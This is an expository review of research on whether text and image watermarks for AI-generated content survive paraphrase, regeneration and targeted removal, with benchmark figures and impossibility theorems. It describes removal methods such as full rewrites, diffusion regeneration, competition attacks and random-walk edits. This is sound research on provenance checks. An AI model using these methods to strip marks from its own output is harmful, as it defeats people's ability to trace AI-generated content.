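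Tamim and Khan (2026) asked in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* whether watermark evidence would stand up in court. Their result is even bleaker, but it deserves less weight. Paraphrase removed every green-list and Unigram mark that their detectors had found, and 58 of 59 SynthID-Text marks. But the detectors had recognised only 17 to 30 per cent of the texts before paraphrase. The 100 green-list paraphrases in this count also came from just nine original texts, so they are far from independent. A more useful finding is that their version of the SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

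The question now matters in practice because companies mark text on a large scale. Anthropic marks the output of all Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, including output obtained through other companies' cloud services. It gives only some organisations access to the detector, which limits outside testing. Android Authority reports that the marks can survive some editing, which is consistent with the tests of similar watermarks but doesn't imply that they survive a full rewrite. Tamim and Khan point out that a Californian law requires disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that none of the word-choice watermarks in these tests meets.

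Text drafted by a person can also end up watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release could acquire the mark if Claude merely tidied or translated it. The watermark identifies the model that produced the final wording, which may not be the source of the ideas.

### Marks in the meaning of sentences

If paraphrase keeps the meaning, a watermark could use the meaning as its carrier. The best-known early attempt is SemStamp, by Hou and colleagues. It uses an embedding that maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby points. Three random planes divide the embedding space into eight regions, and a hash of one sentence's region determines which two regions the next sentence may fall in. The model keeps writing candidate sentences until one lands in an allowed region, well away from its edges. The detector counts the sentences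 in allowed regions.

With SemStamp, the model had to write nearly 14 sentences on average for each one it kept, and generation was about 21 times slower than normal. But the watermark survived paraphrase better than the green list did. After GPT-3.5 rewrote news texts one sentence at a time, the detector still recognised 34 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, twice the share for the green list.

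SemStamp depends on the boundaries between sentences, which paraphrasing one sentence at a time preserves. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rewrite whole passages and found that it usually split some sentences or merged others. On texts based on book summaries, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, SemStamp's detection fell from 91 to 22 per cent. Hou and colleagues had reported 71 per cent for sentence-by-sentence rewriting of the same kind of text. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but deleting a fifth of the sentences without any paraphrasing also lowered detection to about 50 per cent. SemStamp's carrier is therefore partly structural. A sentence's meaning counts only in combination with the sentence before it, and a paraphraser can separate the two without changing what the passage says.

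SemStamp's successor, k-SemStamp, replaces the random regions with clusters learned from the kind of text the model will write. *k-SemStamp* (2024) claims considerable robustness to paraphrase by GPT-3.5, but in the tests by Li and colleagues it did no better than SemStamp. Its detection rate was 17 per cent on the book summaries and 6 per cent on web text.

Li and colleagues' own watermark, AliMark, does not depend on the previous sentence. It reads eight bits from the embedding of each sentence and compares them with a fixed secret sequence. For each new sentence, the model writes 64 candidates and keeps the one whose bits match best. The detector tries joining neighbouring sentences and splitting single ones, and it allows for missing or extra sentences when it lines the bits up with the secret sequence. After GPT-3.5 rewrote whole passages, the detector recognised 67 per cent of the book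 texts and 52 per cent of the web texts, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With 8 candidates per sentence instead of 64, it recognised only 30 per cent of the book texts.

SemField, by Gumma and colleagues, uses a direction in the embedding space as its secret key. For each sentence, the software again chooses among 64 candidates, this time to push the combined embedding of the whole text as far as possible along that direction. In a stronger variant, the first sentence determines whether to push forwards or backwards. The detector adds up the embeddings of all the sentences and measures how far the sum points along the secret line. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the sum, and splitting one in two changes it only a little.

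Gumma and colleagues tested these watermarks side by side. The table gives the share of texts recognised at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, for two small models that continued news stories.

| Watermark | What carries it | Untouched | Pegasus, one sentence at a time | Full rewrite by a current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Each word, given the word before | 100% | 72–80% | 4–11% |
| SynthID-Text | Each word, given the four before | 100% | 54–59% | 8–11% |
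| SemStamp | Each sentence's meaning, given the sentence before | 98–100% | 72–74% | 9–13% |
| AliMark | The meanings of the sentences, roughly in order | 99% | 81–88% | 37–48% |
| SemField (stronger variant) | The meanings of all the sentences together | 100% | 95% | 69–76% |

The less a mark depends on neighbouring words or sentences, the better it survives the full rewrite, but the exact percentages are less certain. Li and colleagues recognised only about 1 per cent of green-list texts after Pegasus paraphrased them, compared with 72 to 80 per cent here and 82 per cent in the news test by Hou and colleagues. Differences in implementation may explain the gap, but nobody has established which ones. SemField's figures also come from its inventors, and k-SemStamp performed less well than claimed when a rival group tested it.

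A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for many uses. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 100 students. For one of the two models in the table, the full rewrite lowered the average SemField score, which is measured in standard deviations like the green-list score, from 4.6 to 3.2. A stricter threshold of 4 would therefore miss most of the rewritten texts. Longer texts may help less than they do with a green list, because sentences on the same topic have similar embeddings and SemField is designed to give no credit for repetition. Human-written texts also scored somewhat higher than the theory predicts, so the threshold needs to be based on real samples.

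The most important drawback of SemField may be its effect on content. A green list influences the choice between words like "large" and "big", while SemField influences the choice between sentences that can say different things. That is harmless in the experiments, where a model continues a news story from its opening sentence and can invent almost anything. A model that summarises a bridge inspection has far fewer acceptable sentences to choose from. If it has to report two cracked bolts, it can vary the order and emphasis, but it can't change the facts to get a more suitable embedding. The limit that Motwani and colleagues proved for hidden messages applies here too. What survives an ideal paraphraser can't exceed the model's freedom in choosing what to say. No comparable test has shown how well semantic watermarks work on summaries, translations or factual answers, which leave little of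 that freedom.

### Marks trained into the model

All of these watermarks depend on software that runs alongside the model. If a company publishes the model, users can run it without that software. Some researchers therefore train the model so that its ordinary output carries the mark. For example, Gu and colleagues train a second model to imitate text from a watermarked model, until the second model favours green words without the software.

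Such training changes what produces the mark, but the green-list pattern is still in the words and just as exposed to paraphrase. *OpenMarkX* (2025) introduces another trained mark, OpenMark, and compares it with earlier ones. After Dipper paraphrased the text, OpenMark's AUC was 0.90 or 0.87, depending on how much Dipper reordered the text, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the best earlier method. Stronger rewriting had a much larger effect. After one rewrite by a recent 9-billion-parameter model, with false alarms at 1 per cent, 25 per cent of texts were still detectable for one of the two methods compared and 32 per cent for the other. After three rewrites in a row, the figures were 12 and 17 per cent. When the rewriting program could check its drafts against each method's private detector or key, almost no texts were still detectable.

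Anyone who has the model can also continue training it, which may gradually remove a trained mark. Gumma and colleagues mention a method, PRO, that is meant to make the mark resist such changes.

A watermark can also depend on the inner workings of a particular model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents one for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. The detector runs the text through the model again and uses each token's route to find where the mark should be. Paraphrase changes the tokens and therefore their routes, and detection fell to 35 per cent for one model and 57 per cent for another. In the same test, paraphrases averaged 0.63 against their sources on a scale of meaning similarity where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt averaged 0.13. The paraphrases kept much of the content that a fresh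 answer would have replaced, but lost about half of the marks.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Many texts carry no watermark, so some detectors look for general signs of machine writing. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many small changes to a text and uses a language model to estimate how probable each version is. Models tend to assign a higher probability to their own writing than to slightly altered versions of it, and this difference tends to be smaller for human writing. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text.

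Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, built a paraphrasing model, Dipper, to test such detectors. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's detection rate from 70 to 5 per cent while largely preserving the meaning. DetectGPT's signal therefore depended on the particular wording. Another model's paraphrase is still machine writing, but the first model no longer assigns it a higher probability than close rewordings of it.

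Trained classifiers can do better, but it isn't always clear what they have learned. Liang and colleagues trained one to recognise watermarked text in general, and it caught many texts that the watermarks' own detectors missed after paraphrase by Dipper. But all the watermarked examples came from one model and all the unmarked ones came from ChatGPT, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two models' writing apart rather than to detect watermarks. A comparison with unmarked text from the first model would have shown which it had learned.

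Krishna and colleagues proposed that companies instead keep a record of everything their models write and search it for a close match. With a database of 15 million generated texts, this method detected between 80 and 97 per cent of paraphrases, again with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It compares the content of a paraphrase with that of the stored original, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve, so it needs no statistical trace in the text.

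The resemblance also lies partly in the wording. BM25, the search method that worked best in the experiments, counts the words that two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. Paraphrasers usually leave names, numbers and technical terms alone, because changing them would change the meaning. In the bridge summary, "Monday", "crew" and "bolts" would help to find the original even if every other word had changed.

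Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared this kind of retrieval with the green-list watermark. Retrieval did as well or better when GPT-3.5 or Dipper had paraphrased the whole text, but the watermark did better when a few machine-written passages sat unchanged inside a longer human document, because the surrounding text made the document less similar to anything in the database. Unlike a watermark, retrieval requires the company to store its users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns, and it can't identify text from models whose owners keep no records.

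Two other detectors test a text by transforming it. In *DNA-GPT* (2023), Yang, Cheng and colleagues cut a text in the middle, give the first half to a language model and have it write several new endings. They then count the phrases that the new endings share with the original one. If the model wrote the text, the original ending should share more phrases with the new ones, because it is also a typical sample of what the model writes after that beginning. This is resampling, so a positive result points to the model as the source. But the comparison relies on exact phrases, which a paraphrase by a different model would break up. It can also mislead when the beginning leaves few possible endings, as in a recipe or a standard legal clause, because a human writer would use many of the same phrases.

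*Raidar* (2024), by Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, instead has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much changes. Models tend to change human writing more than machine writing, apparently because machine writing is already close to what they would generate. A machine paraphrase shouldn't remove this signal, since it replaces one model's wording with another's, and the rewriting model may change the new wording just as little. The signal is in the text's form and reflects how close the wording is to a model's, whoever wrote the first version.

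## Do image watermarks survive reconstruction and regeneration?

Most modern image watermarks survive everyday edits such as compression or brightness changes, but many faint ones disappear when a generative model rebuilds the picture. The most durable watermarks shape the picture from the start of its generation, so a close copy tends to reproduce them along with the scene. They are harder to run at scale, and Google's widely used watermark does not work this way.

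### Where an image can hold a mark

Three designs appear in many of the tests. One of them, StegaStamp (2020), adds a faint pattern to a finished picture. Its inventors trained one neural network to hide a string of bits in the pixels and another to read it back. They distorted the images during training to help the mark survive being printed and photographed.

Many image generators first produce a compressed code, then use the decoder half of an autoencoder to turn it into pixels. Stable Signature (2023) retrains this decoder so that every picture it produces contains a fixed string of bits as a watermark.

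Tree-Ring, also from 2023, puts its watermark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. That noise can be described as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Tree-Ring overwrites a few of those frequencies with a secret pattern, the key, which looks like concentric rings on a frequency chart. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) explains that the pattern passes through the whole generation process and has no particular location in the finished picture. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares it with the key.

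When a watermark is a string of bits, the detector counts how many of the bits it reads from a picture match the mark. An unmarked picture matches about 16 bits of a 32-bit mark by chance. Zhao and colleagues required at least 23 matches, which occurs by chance in about one in 100 unmarked pictures.

### A guarantee that small marks disappear

The method that Zhao and colleagues studied first converts the watermarked picture to a representation, which can be the pixels themselves or a compressed code. It then adds random noise to every number in that representation, and a generative model or another denoiser rebuilds a picture from the noisy version. The method needs no knowledge of the watermark's key or detector.

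They proved a limit on how well any detector can do afterwards. If the detector raises false alarms on a fraction *a* of unmarked pictures, the fraction of marked pictures it misses is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − d), where d = LΔ / σ.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Δ is the length of the mark, meaning the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. L is the factor by which the representation stretches or shrinks the mark, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. (The paper's proof divides by σ² in places, but that is a slip, and the theorem itself has the correct form.)

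The limit is the same as for a detector that is given one number and must say which of two normal distributions it came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages are *d* apart. The table shows the best possible result at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Size of the mark divided by the noise, d | Most marked pictures a detector can catch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
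| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |

The proof compares a picture with its marked version. After the noise is added, each has a cloud of possible representations, and the centres of the two clouds are at most LΔ apart. Only the position along the line between the centres helps to tell the clouds apart, so the problem reduces to the guessing game. By the data processing inequality, rebuilding the picture can't make detection easier. The limit holds even for a detector given exact copies of both versions, and a real detector has much less information.

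A second theorem, on image quality, shows that if a model can restore a noisy unmarked picture, it can restore the marked version nearly as reliably. For example, if d is 1 and the model fails on the unmarked picture once in a million attempts, it fails on the marked version less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

The guarantee doesn't strictly cover variational autoencoders used without extra noise, because the amount of randomness in their codes depends on the picture and could itself reveal the watermark. In practice, these autoencoders still removed several watermarks very effectively.

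### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee is weaker than it first appears, because the ratio *d* divides the length of the whole mark by the standard deviation of the noise in each number. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. A mark that changes each of them by 1 per cent of the range from black to white has a length of 0.01 × √196,608, or about 4.4 times that range. Reducing *d* to 1 by adding noise to the pixels would therefore require a standard deviation of 4.4 times the full range, which would leave almost nothing of the picture.

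The guarantee is therefore mainly useful when the representation shrinks the mark. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a representation that keeps only the directions in which natural pictures vary. If it keeps one direction in 100, a random pattern shrinks to about a tenth of its length, so a tenth of the noise is enough. They report that learned representations shrank the marks they tested. A designer could instead shape a mark so that a particular representation enlarges it. That would protect the mark against regeneration through that representation, but not against noise added to the pixels.

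Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, independently proved a similar limit for purification. They define the size of a mark as the distance between the populations of marked and unmarked pictures, and their theorem limits the sum of two error rates:

missed marks + false alarms ≥ 2Φ(−d/2).

With d = 1, the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 62 per cent. Once a detector reaches this limit, it can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues gives a tighter limit when false alarms have to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, still with d = 1, the limit on the sum implies that a detector misses at least 61 per cent of marked pictures, while their theorem implies that it misses at least 91 per cent.

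In experiments, faint marks disappear at much lower noise levels than the theorems require. Zhao and colleagues tested four marks on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures. Regeneration removed three of the marks from more than 99 per cent of the images, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The fourth, StegaStamp, disappeared only when a diffusion model regenerated the images with a lot of noise. The other three were probably easy to remove because real detectors are far from ideal and denoisers discard patterns that don't belong in a natural picture. The experiments are therefore better evidence about existing marks, while the theorems also apply to small marks that nobody has invented yet.

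### Large marks

The guarantee doesn't cover a mark that visibly changes the picture, because its Δ is too large. Saberi and colleagues measured the length of several marks in pixels and in the compressed code of one autoencoder. They then purified 100 marked pictures at three strengths. The table gives the AUC at each strength, where 0.5 is chance.

| Mark | Length in pixels | Length in the code | AUC, light noise | AUC, medium | AUC, heavy |
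|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| WatermarkDM | 7 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 17 | 118 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Tree-Ring | 118 | 53 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

RivaGAN and WatermarkDM are faint marks that neural networks add to the pixels. Tree-Ring's mark is 28 times as large as RivaGAN's, so noise that brings *d* to 1 for RivaGAN leaves it at 28 for Tree-Ring. At 28, the theorem allows practically perfect detection but doesn't guarantee it, since a large mark can still be easy to remove in some other way.

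For Tree-Ring, "the length of the mark" means something slightly different, because the software never had an unmarked picture to alter. The length is measured against the picture that the model would have made without the rings. The two pictures can differ in composition even though both suit the prompt. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park, the marked and unmarked versions show the same things but are clearly different pictures.

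### The WAVES benchmark

*WAVES* (2024), by An, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues, compared StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring under 26 kinds of alteration, using three collections of pictures and a strict false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It also combined eight measures of image quality into one damage score, on which 0.1 and 0.9 mark the 10th and 90th percentiles of damage among all altered pictures in the study.

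The results in the table are averages over several strengths. The ranges for damage cover the three marks.

| Alteration | Damage | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction by an autoencoder of the kind used in generators | 0.21–0.24 | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Reconstruction by another type of autoencoder | 0.34–0.35 | 52% | 83% | 100% |
| One regeneration by a diffusion model | 0.30–0.33 | 0.1% | 61% | 94% |
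| Two regenerations | 0.33–0.37 | 0.1% | 51% | 94% |
| Four regenerations | 0.44–0.48 | 0% | 44% | 91% |
| Cropping and resizing | 0.45–0.46 | 99.5% | 33% | 54% |
| Rotation | 0.62–0.65 | 59% | 38% | 36% |

Stable Signature's watermark does not survive the most faithful reconstruction in the table. The mark is in the fine detail that its retrained decoder adds, and a different decoder replaces that detail with its own. The mark survives cropping almost perfectly because the remaining part of the picture still contains the original decoder's detail. Tree-Ring's mark survives the same reconstruction nearly intact, but cropping removes it from two-thirds of pictures.

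Repeating the regeneration harms image quality more than it helps remove the watermark. Going from one regeneration to four lowers detection by another 17 percentage points for Tree-Ring and only 3 for StegaStamp, while the damage to the image increases by almost half.

These figures contradict an earlier result from Zhao and colleagues, who still detected at least 99.4 per cent of Tree-Ring marks after autoencoder or diffusion regeneration. But they tested Tree-Ring at only one strength per method and accepted ten times as many false alarms. As with text watermarks, a detector can also miss many marks despite a high AUC, such as the 0.98 that Saberi and colleagues found at medium strength. Tree-Ring survives light regeneration, but less well than the early tests indicated.

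StegaStamp and Tree-Ring also rank differently in the two studies. Tree-Ring did better under heavy purification by Saberi and colleagues, who added the noise to the pixels, while StegaStamp did better in *WAVES*, where the noise was added to a compressed code. This fits the lengths that Saberi and colleagues measured, since Tree-Ring's mark is longer in pixels and StegaStamp's is longer in the code. The explanation is tentative because their autoencoder was not the one used in *WAVES*, but it would follow from the theory. A mark's size, and therefore its chance of survival, depends on the representation in which the noise is added.

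### The removal challenge

StegaStamp did well against attacks that made no use of how it works. The NeurIPS 2024 competition "Erasing the Invisible" also tested watermarks against entrants who knew which algorithm had been used. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks of 300 watermarked images each. In one, entrants knew the algorithm but not its settings, and in the other they knew neither. The organisers scored entrants on how many watermarks a detector still found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and on how little image quality dropped.

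Knowing the watermark's design made attacks much more effective. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes a competition entry that came fifth out of 65. It left no detectable StegaStamp mark in any of 150 test pictures, with little loss of quality. In *WAVES*, 91 per cent of StegaStamp marks survived four rounds of general-purpose regeneration.

Tree-Ring has a similar weakness. It resisted Saberi and colleagues' general purification well, but they lowered its AUC to 0.14 with tiny pixel changes aimed at its detector. An AUC below 0.5 means that the altered marked pictures tended to score lower than unmarked ones. Such targeted tests measure how secure a mark is, but they are less useful for finding its carrier because they may disturb only what the detector measures.

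### Meaning or layout?

With Tree-Ring, the prompt supplies the astronaut, the horse and the park, and the ring pattern affects which of the many possible pictures of them the model produces. A full description of the scene would reveal nothing about the key. Researchers often call Tree-Ring a "semantic" watermark, which suggests that the picture's meaning carries the watermark. Zhao and colleagues use the word only for their looser standard of similarity, which a picture can meet without having the same meaning in every detail.

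Survival under regeneration can't show whether the mark is in the picture's layout or its subject, because a moderate regeneration keeps both. Cropping and rotation are more informative. They leave the astronaut on the horse, but Tree-Ring's detector then finds only about a third of the marks. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which suggests that shifting the picture by a few pixels can be enough to make detection fail. These changes would make no difference if the detector relied on the picture's meaning, so it relies on where things are. The pattern may well still be present after the shift, and a detector that first realigned the picture might find it.

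Tallam, Cava and colleagues found in *Removing Watermarks with Partial Regeneration using Semantic Information* (2025) that partially regenerating an image, guided by its content, defeated Tree-Ring while leaving the picture's apparent meaning intact. This also suggests that the watermark is in the layout rather than the meaning. A more direct test would compare how well the watermark survives when only the subject changes and when only the layout changes.

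Some methods identify a picture by its overall resemblance to another. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) attributes a picture by its similarity to what the author generated, without hiding a signal in it. Regeneration did not defeat this method in any of the tests on two image models. A close copy has to resemble the original, so it keeps the evidence that the method uses. The same is true of text databases that detect a paraphrase by its similarity to a stored original.

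### Newer marks

Several successors to Tree-Ring also put the watermark in the starting noise. RingID gives the rings stronger, fixed values, which makes them easier to detect, but *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) reports that this leaves ring-like flaws in the images. Gaussian Shading uses the key to choose all of the starting noise. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) explains that the noise still has the usual normal distribution, so the mark does not reduce image quality.

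In the broadest recent comparison, Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks, 26 of which are added to finished pictures, against 34 kinds of alteration. Most of the modern marks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops. Regeneration did the most damage, especially with FLUX, a recent image generator, and left very little of most marks added to finished pictures. Gaussian Shading and another starting-noise mark, MaXsive, survived it much better. No mark survived every alteration, and rotation defeated many otherwise robust marks.

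The older kind of purification was relatively weak in this comparison, although it had removed most of the faint marks that Saberi and colleagues tested in 2023. Many newer watermarking methods are trained against a wide range of distortions, which may explain some of the difference. But regeneration models have also improved, and *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) points out that regeneration becomes more effective as they do, without extra effort from the user. A mark that survives regeneration now may therefore be removed by a later model.

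Abud and colleagues conclude that only marks made during generation reliably survive regeneration. This is too broad if it includes Stable Signature, which is made during generation but almost completely disappeared in *WAVES*. Its mark comes from the decoder and influences only the final details of the picture, whereas a mark in the starting noise influences the whole composition. The newer benchmark's exact detection rates for marks made of bits also need some caution, because it calculates the false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent by assuming that bits read from unmarked pictures behave like fair coin flips, which is often untrue.

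Starting-noise marks have limits too. *SERUM* (2026) tested its own mark and several older ones at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Two of the older marks, RingID and GaussMarker, did well after light regeneration, but their detection rates fell sharply after heavy regeneration. SERUM's detector found more than 99 per cent of its marks after light regeneration and 88 to 91 per cent after heavy regeneration. When a model turned the picture into a video, it found only 58 per cent.

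A mark's performance can also depend on the image generator. *CLaW* (2026) reports a mark that stayed readable after regeneration on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Several rival marks did well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but much worse on FLUX.1. The SERUM and CLaW results come from the marks' inventors, and rival groups have not yet confirmed them.

### Google's choice

Google uses SynthID-Image to mark all the images that its AI models generate. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) reports that the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A neural network adds the mark to the finished picture, so the mark is one of the types that regeneration damages most.

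One reason for this choice is that Google has many image models and replaces them often. A mark built into the generation process would tie the detector to a particular model, while one added afterwards works for all of them. Another reason is that Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run far more often than marking, for example whenever a search engine or social network checks a picture. Tree-Ring's detector has to run a diffusion model backwards for each check, which would take a lot of computation at that scale.

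SynthID-Image performs very well in the situations Google designed it for. Gowal and colleagues tested a version they supply to partners on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday changes, including crops, rotations, filters and compression. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it detected 99.98 per cent of the marks on average, and 99.72 per cent when each change was at its most severe. The next best watermark detected 91 and 83 per cent respectively.

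These tests did not include regeneration by a diffusion model. Gowal and colleagues say only that they ensured robustness against weak, readily available regeneration models, such as autoencoders, and they give no detection rates for them. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID-Image withstood one simple removal method but failed against stronger ones. That test relied on Gemini to judge whether a mark was present and used only 20 pictures, too few for a reliable failure rate, but its results agree with the larger tests of similar marks.

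Gowal and colleagues don't expect the watermark to work alone. They explored keeping an embedding of each generated picture and searching these embeddings for a match, which could catch a regenerated copy that has lost its watermark. But the storage is costly and false alarms become more common as the database grows, so they suggest keeping each embedding only for a limited time.

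## Can any watermark survive every change that keeps quality?

Probably no watermark can survive every change that keeps quality, if the person changing the output can recognise a good one and doesn't need to keep what it says. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, such a person can remove any watermark without knowing its key or how it works. The method may need a very large number of changes, and it has had mixed results in tests. Some watermarks are proven to survive changes, but only up to a stated size.

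### A random walk through good answers

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is about *strong* watermarks. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A *weak* watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes.

Suppose a model writes a watermarked essay. Someone replaces a few words at random, keeps the new version if it deserves at least the same grade, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. After enough rounds, the essay is practically a random draw from the good essays this process can reach. It no longer depends on what the model wrote, so it can match the model's watermark only by chance.

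The argument makes two assumptions.

1. The person can score the quality of any response to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging is usually no harder than writing, so the watermarked model could itself be the judge.

2. The person has a source of random changes. Each change has at least some fixed chance, say one in two, of keeping the quality as high as before. The changes must also connect the good responses, so that a series of them can lead from any good response to any other without passing through a bad one, and they must not go round in a fixed cycle.

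A walk that meets these conditions settles into a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities for its position that doesn't depend on where it started. Its *mixing time* is the number of steps it takes to get close to this distribution.

The last step of the proof uses the detector's false-alarm rate. A watermark depends on a random secret key, and a useful detector must rarely flag a text unrelated to the key, for example for only one possible key in 100. The judge and the random changes don't use the key, so by the end of the walk the text is almost independent of it. In this example, the detector then flags the text about 1 per cent of the time.

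The theorem guarantees success in only about half of cases, or 45 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. This is because it assumes that the changes connect responses of median quality or better, and the model's first response may fall below the median half the time. If the changes also connect worse responses, the success rate rises towards 90 per cent.

The number of changes is proportional to the mixing time, which the theorem doesn't give for real text. If words didn't affect each other, the mixing time would be short. Redrawing one random word of a 200-word text at each step would reach every word in about 1,180 steps on average, or twice as many if the judge rejected half of the changes. But real words constrain each other, so mixing can take longer. For example, changing a few words at a time can't turn an essay in favour of a new bridge into one in favour of a tunnel unless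 the muddled versions in between are also good essays.

### What the theorem rules out

If the assumptions hold and the mixing time is manageable, no strong watermark is possible for text or images, whether the key is public or secret. This holds whether the mark is in the wording or the meaning, because the judge checks only whether the response is good. Zhang and colleagues stress that the final essay only has to earn the same grade as the first, so it could reach the opposite conclusion.

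The walk is therefore closer to regeneration than to paraphrase. It keeps the prompt and the standard of quality, and given enough time it replaces everything else. That would suit a student who needs any good essay, but not someone who wants to pass on the findings of a particular inspection. For that person, the judge would also have to reject any change of meaning, which would limit the walk to faithful paraphrases. It would then erase a mark in the wording but could leave one in the meaning.

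The theorem doesn't apply to a prompt with only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. A watermark couldn't work there either, because both the watermark and the walk need several good answers to choose from. The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers that detect machine writing without a key, because its proof relies on the key being random. The walk is useful only to someone whose own models are weaker than the watermarked one, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model could ask that model for an answer instead.

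### Does the walk work in practice?

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three text watermarks in 200-token passages from Llama 2, an open model from 2023, using a weaker model to make the changes. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, well below the usual detection threshold of 4. GPT-4 strongly preferred the original passage only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than it strongly preferred the changed one. It also strongly preferred the watermarked passage to the weaker model's own attempt in all 40 comparisons, so the weaker model could not have written passages of that quality alone.

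In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the two assumptions more directly. They took two responses to the same prompt, changed one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so none of the walks had become independent of its starting text. The quality judges were also unreliable. Compared with human judgements, the best one scored 77 per cent on F1, a measure that counts both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The walks removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases, and in about 10 per cent after people excluded the texts that had become worse.

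The result about origins doesn't mean that watermarks are hard to remove. Once a walk's text can no longer be traced to its starting text, the watermark is certainly gone, but it may disappear much earlier. Anyone can match a paraphrase to its source because it keeps the subject and the facts, yet full rewrites by a current model removed most green-list marks in tests by Gumma and colleagues. The 26 per cent figure is better evidence about removal, but it applies to step-by-step changes by models from 2024 or earlier.

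Repeated paraphrase is also a walk, but each step changes more of the text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had models paraphrase news texts of about 300 tokens up to five times in a row. Detection of the green-list watermark fell from 99 to 10 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. However, people judged that only 70 per cent of one paraphraser's rewrites preserved the content well. In one published example, an operation to remove an appendix became an operation to remove a large cancer and five smaller growths.

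### How far apart are human and machine text?

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit for any detector of machine text. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The limit is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2,

where AUROC is another name for the AUC of the earlier tests. The proof starts from the definition of TV. Whatever threshold a detector uses, its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100 per cent. Averaging the highest allowed detection rate over all false-alarm rates gives the formula.

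| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts a detector can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.98 | 81% |

The limit hardly constrains a watermark on untouched text. Watermarked text looks very different from human text to someone with the key, so TV can be close to 1. The limit matters more after paraphrasing. If TV is 0.2 between a model's paraphrases of a passage and human texts with the same meaning, a detector can flag the paraphrases at most 20 percentage points more often than the human texts.

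Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, which would make detection steadily harder. Their evidence is thin. They compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that the estimated distance from human text fell as the models got larger. But there are too many possible texts to measure this distance directly, so they first sorted all tokens into five groups. Merging tokens can hide differences but not create them, so the true distance may not have fallen. The traces that Modarres and colleagues found in newer models also count against the argument. If two models both write text close to human text, their outputs must be close to each other, yet a classifier could usually tell those models' free writing apart.

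### More text gives more evidence

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replies that a detector can use several texts. Suppose 60 per cent of a bot's posts contain a link, 40 per cent of a person's do, and nothing else distinguishes them. For one post, TV is 0.2. For 40 independent posts it is about 0.8, so the best possible detector moves from the first row of the table to the last. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single post, so halving TV quadruples the number of posts.

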